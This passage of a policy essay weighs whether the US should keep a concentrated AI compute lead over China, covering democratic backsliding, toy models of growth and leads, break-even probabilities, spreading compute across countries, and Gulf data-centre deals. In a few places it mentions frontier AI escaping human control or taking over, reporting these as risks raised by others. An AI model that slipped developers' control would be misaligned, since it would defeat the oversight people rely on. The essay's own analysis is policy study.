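Even if he and Lalwani are right, their argument should reassure mainly China and Russia. Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on America's for protection. Most of the countries that would depend on American compute under concentration could not deter an American government that turned on them.

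Economic growth could also put the leading state beyond anyone's reach. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson starts from the fact that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. AI could change this by letting an economy turn its output into more workers, so that growth speeds up as output rises. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y:

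dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. A country that starts twice as large grows twice as fast from the first day, and the ratio between the two countries keeps widening. The formula eventually predicts infinite output, so it can only describe a phase of growth.

One objection is that countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so the rest of the world could together outgrow the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Forethought is more convinced by the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader invents. To stop them, Washington would have to prevent American companies from selling their best products abroad. This would slow American growth, and the companies would oppose it.

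According to the essay, the United States is probably not coordinated enough to do this, but it could happen in two ways. The more likely is that America and its allies extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is that a small group seizes power in Washington, uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and blocks whatever sales it likes. On this account, rivalry between American companies protects both foreigners and Americans, and a coup would remove that protection.

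Allies could also be outgrown by their own partners. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold a bloc together, but that would do little to protect the smaller members if the largest one gave up the ideology.

### How much a lead of months is worth

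All this assumes that the lead lasts. Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, according to RAND's companion post to *Decisive Economic Advantage*. In that paper, Sytsma (2026) models two economies to find out when an AI lead might last. The model gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, then tracks the gaps in AI quality, in how widely each side uses AI, and in hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use teaches developers how to improve it, which tends to widen the lead, while imitation by the follower tends to narrow it.

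A stripped-down version without hardware shows the main idea. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use:

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

The positive numbers a and b measure how fast each gap would close by itself, while β and ρ measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The follower catches up if a × b is greater than β × ρ, and the lead grows if it is smaller.

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with several sets of made-up values. In his "scaling wall" case, a × b is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, while β × ρ is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, and the follower returns to parity after starting six months behind. In his "development flywheel" case, a × b is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, while β × ρ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The leader starts with the same six-month advantage but pulls far ahead, even though its AI never learns to improve itself.

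A lead of months could fade or become permanent, depending on feedbacks that nobody has measured. Thousands of simulations across wide ranges of parameter values produced both outcomes. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that developers keep it under control, and both assumptions may make the leader's position look stronger than it is. Followers' countermeasures worked much better while the gap was small, which suggests that followers benefit from acting early.

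### Pressure on countries that depend on American AI

A government can coerce countries that rely on its companies' AI, even without a military advantage. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries run on American models, Washington can threaten to cut off access unless it gets its way on trade or military bases. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a future in which countries without their own frontier AI permanently lose the means to compete in world markets and politics, though it cautions that reality may be more complicated.

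The strength of the threat depends partly on how many companies sell American AI. Forethought expects that AI to be most valuable when companies combine it with foreign factories, workers and raw materials. If several American developers compete to supply a German manufacturer, the manufacturer may keep most of the gains, whereas a single seller could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains itself. A president who controlled all the developers could make them act as a single seller, and foreign customers would lose much of their bargaining power.

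But threats cost American companies revenue and encourage customers to try Chinese models or build their own, so they would stop working if Washington used them too often. A healthy democracy can also threaten its allies, and American voters may not mind. Backsliding would matter because it would remove domestic opponents of these threats, such as companies that want to keep their customers and legislators who want to keep the alliance.

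### Whether the result could last

Concentrated power does not by itself mean permanent domination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army split, the public revolted or foreigners intervened. AI could weaken most of these threats to a ruler. An automated force that obeys one person can put down a revolt, and it has no officers who might change sides or sympathise with the crowd. Even the ruler's death might change little, because AI systems could continue to act on the ruler's preferences. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that once AI systems run the economy, government and military, the goals their makers chose will become the main force shaping the future.

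There may also be less time to react. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while political institutions move no faster than before. At that pace, about 40 years of progress would occur in a four-year presidential term. They list takeover by humans, as well as by AI, as a danger, and want governments to agree on how to share power before the intelligence explosion.

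This is the most speculative step in the argument. No government has ruled this way. Data centres need replacement chips and other parts, many of which come from abroad. The earlier steps would also have to succeed almost completely, because one opponent with comparable AI might reverse the result.

### If nobody controls the AI

A leader can rule through AI only if the AI obeys, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, doubts that it would. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he objects to Amodei's plan for an entente of democracies because he thinks developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to knowing how to control it. AGI could do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. His objection does not depend on American politics. An American rush to build AGI would push China to do the same, and both would cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race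 ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because everyone loses once either side finishes.

Tegmark would let companies build what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals, as long as it met national safety standards. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could show in numbers that it was safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already must. He expects China to adopt similar standards out of self-interest, just as it regulates drugs and aircraft. Readers objected that even a controllable assistant could help someone build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark replied that sensible standards would also ban unrestricted assistants. Readers also asked what America should do if China refused to cooperate. That question is harder to answer, though he maintained that racing to build AGI would be irrational if it was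 likely to escape human control.

His critique would stand even if American democracy were in perfect health. It also competes with the five-step argument, as one reader's formula in the same discussion makes clear:

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism, given that humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

If Tegmark is right, the last term is small, and so is the danger from a would-be dictator. But supporters of concentration want a lead to give researchers time to raise that term. If they succeed, obedient AI will be available to whoever holds office. American politics therefore matters more as safety work succeeds, unless the AI is loyal to the law rather than to a person.

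### Does a large lead make backsliding more likely?

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, would probably destroy liberal democracy in the United States. Such a race is the most ambitious version of the American plan. Its supporters want the United States to win because the country is a liberal democracy. "Assuming the US maintains this character, we agree," Katzke and Futerman write.

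One argument against racing starts from its supporters' assumption that ASI would give its owner a decisive advantage over every foreign army. If so, it would also give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over every other American. The controller might be one company, the leader of one project or part of the security services. Liberal democracy would survive only through these people's goodwill and competence. Racing would make this worse, because the winners would have built the system quickly and in secret, with no public say in how it worked.

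Katzke and Futerman add that rivals might attack before the United States finished building the ASI, and that developers might lose control of it. They conclude that each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. An agreement with reliable inspections could therefore keep both countries out of the race.

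In this model, each country is a single player that suffers if its political system collapses. A president who expected to end up in charge of the ASI might value winning alone at more than 10, and would then want to race no matter what China did. Backsliding would undermine both the agreement Katzke and Futerman recommend and the lead they criticise.

Their argument also applies less to chip controls than to a race to build ASI. They accept that a country can preserve a general technological lead without joining such a race. And if AI improves gradually, they expect other countries to keep up well enough that nobody gains a decisive military advantage, whereas their warning about power at home assumes that someone does.

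The domestic danger also depends much more on how Americans divide their compute among themselves than on how much of the world's total they hold. If half of the AI compute in the United States moved to Europe, the country would still have about 36 per cent of the world's total, which is more than three times China's share and presumably more than enough to automate a civil service. Concentration makes backsliding more likely mainly when protecting the lead becomes a reason to merge companies, hide their best models or put them under a president's direct command. Export controls don't require any of these steps, but the arguments for having fewer developers to regulate and fewer sites to guard do tend to support them.

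## The case that a backsliding United States is still better than a Chinese lead

Someone could accept every step of that argument and still want the United States to stay ahead in AI. China is already a one-party state. If the only alternative to an American lead is a Chinese one, even a serious risk that American democracy will fail may be better than near-certain authoritarian control.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a well-known version of this view in *The free world must prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. American politicians now say much the same. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Donald Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and his treasury secretary,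 Scott Bessent, saying that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters".

It is less obvious why people in other countries should agree. In an April 2025 post titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG the US government), Tomás B. (2025), who is neither American nor Chinese, asked whether anyone had ever justified that assumption. The post drew 87 comments on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Commenters disagreed about the answer and about whether it was the right question.

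### Why the United States might be the lesser evil

Erich Grunewald replied to Tomás B. that anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI would meet more resistance in the United States. Voters, judges, journalists and nonprofit groups can all resist, and the Party has far more control over their Chinese counterparts. He also thought the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another commenter objected that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are. That is a fair point about research, but American engineers can take safety concerns to Congress or a newspaper, while Chinese engineers would face a much bigger risk for speaking out.

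A weakened democracy can also recover. Jackson Wagner argued in the same discussion that the United States can change direction every four years, and that voters would probably demand big changes if AI upended their working lives. Even Afterimage, a commenter who distrusted both governments, thought the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would replace Trump within four years.

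Voters sometimes remove a backsliding government. In 2023, Polish voters removed a governing party that had spent eight years bringing the courts under its influence, though repairing the courts has taken much longer than winning the election. But the opposition needs an election it can win before AI makes the government impossible to remove. China has also changed course, most dramatically after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but the Communist Party's own leaders chose the new direction and kept the Party in charge.

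Wagner's other argument was about safety research. He asked for Chinese equivalents of METR, which tests frontier models, and of the American and British government institutes that do similar work. He also asked whether any employee of a Chinese AI company had resigned over safety, as several people have at OpenAI. Mitchell Porter answered with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups. The field exists in China, but it is smaller and less prominent.

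Anthropic agrees that more Chinese researchers and policy experts now worry about these risks, but says Chinese companies' practices have not caught up. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

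Much of the American advantage in safety comes from people outside government: independent testers, nonprofits and employees willing to quit. They could probably keep working through a mild decline in American democracy. But a president who wanted obedient AI companies would have good reason to go after these people, so the advantage would shrink as backsliding got worse.

OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, defends an American lead from an Australian point of view, though he is more generous to China than most who do so. He thinks the average person might live fairly well in a future run by the Party, partly because rulers whom nobody can overthrow have less need to police what people say. His main worry is that such a future would miss most of the good it could have achieved. New moral ideas, such as concern for animals, tend to come from societies that tolerate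 unusual opinions, and he doubts that a handful of Party leaders would look for them.

He also points out that Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but has built liberal institutions, so the problem seems to be the system of government. A LessWrong commenter cited survey evidence that fits this view. In 2011, the political scientist Christian Welzel compared attitudes to personal autonomy, free expression and similar values in 87 countries. The gap between Asia and the West disappeared once he controlled for education and access to information, and Japan ranked above the United States.

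This is good evidence against the idea that Americans would build better AI because they have better values. It also makes the lesser-evil argument more fragile. If American leadership is preferable because of American institutions, there is much less reason to prefer it once those institutions have failed.

### What the difference means to people in other countries

American courts and elections may matter less to foreigners than US foreign policy does. In another forum discussion, *About the US vs. China argument*, one participant argued that foreign policy was the more relevant comparison. He wrote that people who live far from both countries are more likely to encounter American bombs than Chinese ones. The person he was debating saw some merit in this but replied that today's foreign policy might not predict what either country would do with powerful AI.

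The reply is good, because the United States has had far more opportunity to intervene. It has bases and aircraft carriers all over the world, while China has only recently become able to use force far from home. Closer to home, China's record looks worse. JenniferRM, another contributor to the LessWrong debate, cited Beijing's ambitions towards Taiwan and its treatment of Hong Kong, whose freedoms it had promised by treaty to preserve. People in Baghdad and Taipei could reasonably disagree, on the same evidence, about which country they would rather see ahead.

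The two governments may also want different things from foreigners. One commenter suggested a Chinese AI might let other countries keep their own philosophies as long as they did not threaten China, while Americans tend to think democracy is right for everyone. He found American values much more attractive, but thought they made it more likely that one power would dominate the world. Another commenter, martinkunev, said American calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI sounded like calls for global domination.

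JenniferRM saw the same trait more hopefully, arguing that people in almost every country have relatives or others of similar heritage in the United States who wish them well. Afterimage answered that he was worried about the leaders, not the American people. He expected governments to take over AI projects as the projects approached superintelligence, leaving ordinary Americans with little influence over how the AI was used.

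Public goodwill towards foreigners affects policy through elections, lobbying and a free press. Democratic backsliding weakens all three, so an American government could become more dangerous abroad even if most Americans stayed as friendly as before.

### Whether China would be more careful

In the debate started by Tomás B., the commenter MattJ suggested that autocrats might put more restrictions on developing superintelligence, since it could threaten them directly or empower their rivals. On this view, the Chinese Communist Party's preoccupation with control would make it less likely to let an AI escape.

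There is some evidence of Chinese restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", whereas American leaders often talk about it. When Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet at the White House in September 2026 to discuss AI security, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi responding to a request to slow down by saying that if the Americans were worried that their AI was spinning out of control, they should do something about it.

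But China is in second place, so it has not had to decide whether to give up a lead. OscarD points out that because the United States is ahead now, a future Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing hard. China might then behave much as the United States does today. Local officials who found a problem might also hide it from Beijing, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl.

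Even real caution would help with only part of the problem, because an AI obedient enough not to escape is also a better tool for keeping the government in power.

### Whether anyone could be trusted with a decisive lead

Some people think it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first. In the LessWrong debate, the commenter sanyer made the same point as Katzke and Futerman about power at home, and concluded that superintelligence could not be aligned with democracy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the likely result a "snap coup". Its optimistic alternative is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

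If snap coups are likely, the character of a few people may matter more than the constitution they live under. *Beating China to ASI* (2025) takes this view. It predicts that most leaders who are not psychopaths would use near-absolute power mainly to help people, so the important thing is to keep psychopaths out of power. It expresses little confidence in the current leaders of China, the United States and OpenAI, and holds that leaders vary much more within each country than between China and the United States.

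He also considers cases where power is less concentrated. If AI made elections a contest between manipulative advertisements, he would slightly prefer a Chinese lead, because professional elites choose China's leaders. If AI let elites everywhere stop worrying about strikes and revolts, he thinks both countries would become about equally authoritarian. He clearly prefers an American lead only if AI leaves governments much as they are, which he considers the least likely case. Overall, he slightly prefers the United States.

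I find the point about individual leaders persuasive for a very small group acting fast, but less so for anything bigger. A commenter called robo argued that people vary more within countries than between them, but added that this variation can average out in a large bureaucracy. A hundred random Americans asked to write rules for an AI would probably care more about political self-determination than a hundred random Chinese people. David Higgs replied that nobody picks the members of a bureaucracy at random. Still, a would-be dictator has more trouble with a project that needs thousands of people to cooperate than with one that needs six.

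### How likely would backsliding have to be?

People in this debate often disagree about both values and probabilities, and a small calculation can separate the two. niplav (2024) did a similar calculation in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, using a model that repeatedly drew uncertain inputs at random. To niplav's surprise, racing did better than not racing in the model.

A much simpler example is enough here. Suppose that a lead held by a democratic United States is worth 100, a Chinese lead is worth 20, and a lead held by a fully backslid United States is worth 10. These numbers are invented, and stand for how good the future would be, all things considered. If p is the chance that the United States backslides fully while it leads, the expected value of an American lead is:

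100 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 100 − 90p

This is greater than 20 as long as p is below 80/90, or about 89 per cent. So someone could think American democracy will probably fail, and that a dictatorship in Washington would be worse than the one in Beijing, and still prefer an American lead.

In general, if D is the value of a democratic American lead, C of a Chinese lead and B of a backslid American lead, then the break-even chance is:

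p* = (D − C) / (D − B)

If B equals C, the formula gives 100 per cent, so the preference holds at any probability short of certainty. If B is higher than C, the preference holds even at certainty.

The result depends on two gaps: how much better a democratic American lead is than a Chinese one, and how much worse a backslid American lead is. In the example, the first gap is 80 points and the second is 10, so the odds of full backsliding would have to be worse than eight to one. Other views give very different answers:

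| View | D | C | B | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 20 | 10 | 89% |
| A liberal future would be vastly better than anything else | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 99% |
| A Chinese lead would be fairly benign | 100 | 60 | 10 | 44% |
| A backslid America would be a disaster for everyone | 100 | 20 | −100 | 40% |
| Neither country would do much for foreigners | 40 | 30 | 10 | 33% |

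The second row resembles OscarD's position, since he cares most about the difference between a good future and an excellent one. The last row might describe someone in a country that is not an American ally. That person should start to worry at a lower level of risk than an American who supports concentrating compute.

The chance that voters could reverse backsliding makes a large difference. Suppose that even after full backsliding there is some chance of a recovery that restores the whole 100 points. In the original example, a recovery chance of just over 11 per cent is enough to make an American lead preferable even if backsliding is certain. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether backsliding could be locked in, because a supporter who counts on recovery has to believe that AI will leave voters some way to bring it about.

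Greater Chinese caution weakens the case for an American lead only modestly. Suppose that losing control of AI is worth zero whoever loses it, and that China has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control while the United States has only 50 per cent. The chance of backsliding at which the two leads are equally good then falls from 89 to 76 per cent. The American lead starts with such a large advantage in this example that this difference in safety overturns it only if backsliding is also likely.

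The example has only two American outcomes, but real countries can end up between them. A fall in the United States' score on a democracy index is therefore not an estimate of p, the chance that it reaches the worse of the two outcomes.

### A bigger lead is not necessarily better

These arguments compare an American lead with a Chinese one. They do not show that a large American lead is better than a small one, or that either is better than some form of shared control.

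Suppose a smaller American lead would be worth 85 rather than 100 if democracy survived, because there would be less time for safety work, and 40 rather than 10 if democracy failed, because other countries would have enough compute to resist. If p is the probability that democracy fails, the smaller lead has an expected value of 85 − 45p, compared with 100 − 90p for the larger lead. The larger lead is better only if p is below one third.

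If the chance of full backsliding is between 33 and 89 per cent, both leads are better than a Chinese one, but the smaller lead is better than the larger. Someone who answers every worry about American democracy by saying that China would be worse could therefore be right about China and still recommend the wrong policy. If Washington pursued the larger lead by merging AI companies or taking command of them, full backsliding would also become more likely.

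The calculation also starts after someone has won, so it leaves out the risk, raised by Katzke and Futerman, that a rival that expects to lose will attack while the leader is pulling ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, lists three options for such a rival: accept American hegemony, make an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion. It emphasizes that an adversary may fear a surprise move ordered secretly by one national leader. That fear would be more reasonable if the United States had no working checks on its president.

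Rendall and colleagues think that either nuclear power might risk war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. They also say this might not happen, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and an attack on data centres might not work. But the danger would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, which is when a large lead would start to be useful.

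### Is "who leads" the real choice?

Grunewald, who prefers an American lead, points out in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* that people almost never get to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. I think this point should have had more attention. A more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. Both countries already have strong models, and Anthropic put the American lead at several months in May 2026. Most decisions about chips change the length of that gap.

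Chinese companies could still overtake American ones, as they do in the worse future Anthropic describes, and a government that dropped all its export controls would make this more likely. But many decisions, such as whether an ally should host a large cluster, are unlikely to put China ahead.

A lead of a few months is decisive only if a lot happens in those months. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three ideas that became popular with American policymakers: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. If the last two are wrong, the lead could change hands several times. Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a race can give the false impression of a finish line. Bauschard adds that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories,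 schools and hospitals, which would make it unclear what being ahead means.

If both countries have powerful AI, some of the harm people expect from a Chinese lead will happen even if the United States leads. The Chinese government does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, and a six-month-old model may be enough. An American lead might protect Taiwan or deter an attack, but it would not free anyone in Xinjiang. Subtracting 10 points from both American values in the original example to allow for this lowers the break-even chance from 89 to 78 per cent.

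American progress also helps China. Elgan lists several ways Chinese developers pick up American advances, including open-source models, distillation, recruitment and theft. Faster American progress may therefore give both countries more dangerous AI without widening the gap between them by much.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, accepts that it is important for the free world to get advanced AI first, but argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they would help or hurt. A supporter of American leadership can therefore ask for strict rules on American companies, and for limits on what a president may do with their models.

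For people outside the two countries, the competition may be a problem whoever is winning. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. How the two governments deal with each other may also matter as much as which is ahead. Before their talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. A US president with few checks at home might find it easier to agree to a slowdown, but Beijing would have less reason to believe the promise would last.

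## The case for spreading frontier compute across political systems

A smaller American lead protects other countries only if someone else has enough compute to resist a bad government in Washington. Supporters of diversification want to spread compute deliberately so that someone does. They think no single country's politics, however healthy today, should determine what happens with the most powerful AI.

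Advocates of spreading frontier compute disagree about who else should have it. Some would share it only among democracies. Others would include autocracies, so that regimes with different weaknesses could check one another. Still others would have developers publish the weights of capable models.

### Who should have it

The plan that comes closest to sharing among democracies is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It covers "bridge powers", mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere with substantial AI talent and resources. If they coordinated the data centres they have, plan or could soon build, they would probably have enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up after that would cost much more. According to the blueprint's summary, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from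 or work in countries other than the United States and China, and it suggests calling some of them home. That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes researchers from other countries who have long been settled in the United States.

Some people doubt that middle powers can catch up. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises them not to try. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that many of them align with either the United States or China.

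*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, another proposal on that forum, would divide power between states and an international body. The body would control some compute and models, and could deny them to a state that broke the rules. States could act against the body or each other, with measures ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. This system could include autocracies, because it relies on each government's wish not to be dominated much more than on its values.

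Some writers also favour sharing compute widely out of concern for poorer countries. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* draws on three philosophers to argue that American restrictions on chips, models and cloud services can be unjust. Aaron James holds that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and restrictions aimed at China may further disadvantage developing countries that are already behind. Laura Valentini holds that coercive economic systems can become incompatible with equal respect for the people living under them. Charles Beitz argues that economic interdependence creates duties of justice, which on this account would cover compute much as they cover energy or water.

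These three arguments don't depend on democratic backsliding in the United States, which could treat Kenya or Bolivia unfairly even while remaining fully democratic. But they call for different remedies. Reliable access to American models at a reasonable price might satisfy James, whereas Valentini's objection would remain as long as Washington could cut off that access.

The Cairo Review proposes narrower export controls and regional pooling, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, where governments could share research centres and buy hardware together. It predicts that this will work best in countries with liberal institutions, which most countries in that region lack. Giving a country a fair share of compute may do little for its people if the ruler keeps control of the chips.

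Open-weight models spread furthest, and they are already widely available. Bresnick et al. (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. But American companies design nearly all the AI chips now running in data centres, so publishing weights spreads the model without spreading the compute. Washington could not withdraw the published weights, but it could try to stop American cloud companies from running the model. The developer may also keep some control. Moonshot requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model to negotiate with it once their annual sales pass $20 million.

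### One holder or three

Suppose that each country with frontier compute has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning abusive. If only one country has it, there is a 10 per cent chance of abuse with no rival to check it. Spreading the compute across three countries reduces the chance that all holders turn abusive to 0.1 per cent (0.1³), but raises the chance that at least one does to about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

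Which of these matters more depends on whether the other holders can restrain a bad one. One holder is safer than three if a single abuser can do irreparable harm, for example by releasing an engineered virus, but three are far safer if one decent holder can stop the other two. In an intermediate case, the decent holders prevail only if they outnumber the abusers. Abuse then goes unchecked if at least two of the three holders turn bad, which has a probability of 2.8 per cent.

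The sum looks worse if one of the three is an autocracy that already abuses its power:

| Abuse goes unchecked if | One democracy | Three democracies | Two democracies and an abusive autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one holder is abusive | 10% | 27% | 100% |
| Abusers outnumber the rest | 10% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Every holder is abusive | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

Real restraint would work some of the time. Let r be the chance that it works when at least one decent holder is left. With three democracies, the chance of unchecked abuse is:

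0.001 + 0.27 × (1 − r)

This is below 10 per cent if r is above about 63 per cent. With the abusive autocracy in the group, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − r), and r has to be above 91 per cent.

Those figures are demanding, and the likely value of r depends on the type of abuse. Several well-armed states might well stop one of them from conquering its neighbours. They are much less likely to stop it from repressing its own citizens, as Xinjiang shows. Three holders would then mean more chances of AI-enabled repression at home, although each abuser would find it harder to extend that repression abroad.

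An autocracy that represses people at home will not necessarily use AI against other countries. If the chance that it does is 50 per cent rather than 100, the 19 per cent in the table falls to 10, the same as for a single democracy.

But the table's single-holder case does not exist in practice, because China already has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it makes more sense to start with two holders. If China is certain to be abusive and the United States has a 10 per cent chance of being so, the probability that no decent holder remains is 10 per cent. Adding another democracy with the same, independent risk cuts that probability to 1 per cent, while adding another abusive autocracy does not change it.

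This favours sharing with democracies over sharing with everyone. The best reply is that even a repressive government can help check another country's power. Chinese leaders who jail dissidents would still resist an American dictator who tried to dominate China, and the United States would likewise resist Chinese domination. Such a balance of power protects countries strong enough to take part in it, and perhaps some of their neighbours, but it does not protect the dissidents.

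### When holders fail together

The 0.1 per cent figure depends heavily on the three democracies failing independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a common cause that turns all three abusive at once. If that cause doesn't arise, each has about a 5.3 per cent chance of failing separately, so its overall risk is still 10 per cent. The chance that at least one fails drops from 27 to 19 per cent, but the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent, which removes most of the benefit of having three holders.

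AI itself could be such a cause, because if it lets leaders do without soldiers and officials, it will do so in Paris and Tokyo as well as in Washington. The proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence acknowledges that power can concentrate inside states even if every state has equally good AI, because they all face pressure to automate. It relies on monitoring and enforcement between states to relieve that pressure.

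Political movements also cross borders, so several democracies might elect leaders hostile to the courts within the same decade, while a monarchy or a one-party state stayed the same. Spreading compute to other kinds of regime helps with this risk, since they are more likely to fail for different reasons, though they are also more likely to be abusive from the start.

Even a country that stays fully democratic cannot restrain Washington when others need it to if its data centres depend on American chips, software and licences. If three countries hold frontier compute but two depend on the third for supplies, the arrangement is closer to having one holder than three.

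### Proliferation, security and racing

Critics of diversification worry most about proliferation, because each additional government with frontier compute might misuse a dangerous model or let someone else have it. The Cairo Review describes a similar dispute in 1987, when the Pentagon opposed selling India a supercomputer because of India's nuclear weapons programme and ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray anyway. The Cairo Review concludes that officials tend to overestimate the dangers of spreading technology and underestimate the benefits of cooperation, though it still supports restricting what it calls "truly strategic technologies".

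One supercomputer is weak evidence about a model that could help design a pathogen, because a single mistake with such a model might be catastrophic. Inspections and shared off-switches are a better answer to that risk, but they work only while someone controls the hardware and knows where the models are. Governments that share compute could therefore use them, but they would mostly not work if the weights were published.

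More sites also give attackers more places to bomb or steal from. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm a rival. The usual reply is that dispersal limits what any one attack can destroy. The United Arab Emirates seems to agree. After Iranian strikes on the country, officials began planning to split a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi into a network of sites, possibly with some underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Dispersal is a good defence against missiles but a poor one against theft, because thieves need only one copy of the weights.

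*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the main objections to a world with many AI powers. Any of them might attempt a takeover at any time, and they might fail to coordinate even when all would gain from it. Some people add that the United States has a brief chance to take over alone and make Enlightenment values permanent. The essay responds that leaving AGI to one organisation is also substantially dangerous, and that this danger has had less attention. An American takeover is especially unattractive to anyone worried about democratic backsliding, because the plan works only if the United States still holds those values when it takes over. The coordination objection is harder to dismiss, because more competitors probably do leave less time for safety work, and nobody has yet tried the monitoring system meant to prevent this.

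### The Gulf data centres

American companies are now building frontier compute in several Gulf monarchies, none of which is a democracy. Whether these projects spread power across political systems depends on who owns the chips and who can switch them off.

The largest project is the Abu Dhabi campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. Since 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts, 5 gigawatts could power up to 4 million of them, equivalent to a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. G42, an Emirati company, leads the project with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In exchange for chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in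 American data centres.

Most of the chips planned for the UAE were meant for American companies from the start. In May 2025, Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* reported that negotiators were discussing 500,000 chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American firms building in the country. The US approved the first exports that October, but none were for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

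In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced many of the Emirati licence requirements with a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the terms:

- Eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, can bring in advanced chips without a licence, and so can their subsidiaries.
- Emirati government agencies can do the same, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies do not count as agencies.
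- G42 and its affiliate Core42 can too, but their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they have to apply again.
- Other commercial buyers in the Emirates still need a licence or approval to join the list.

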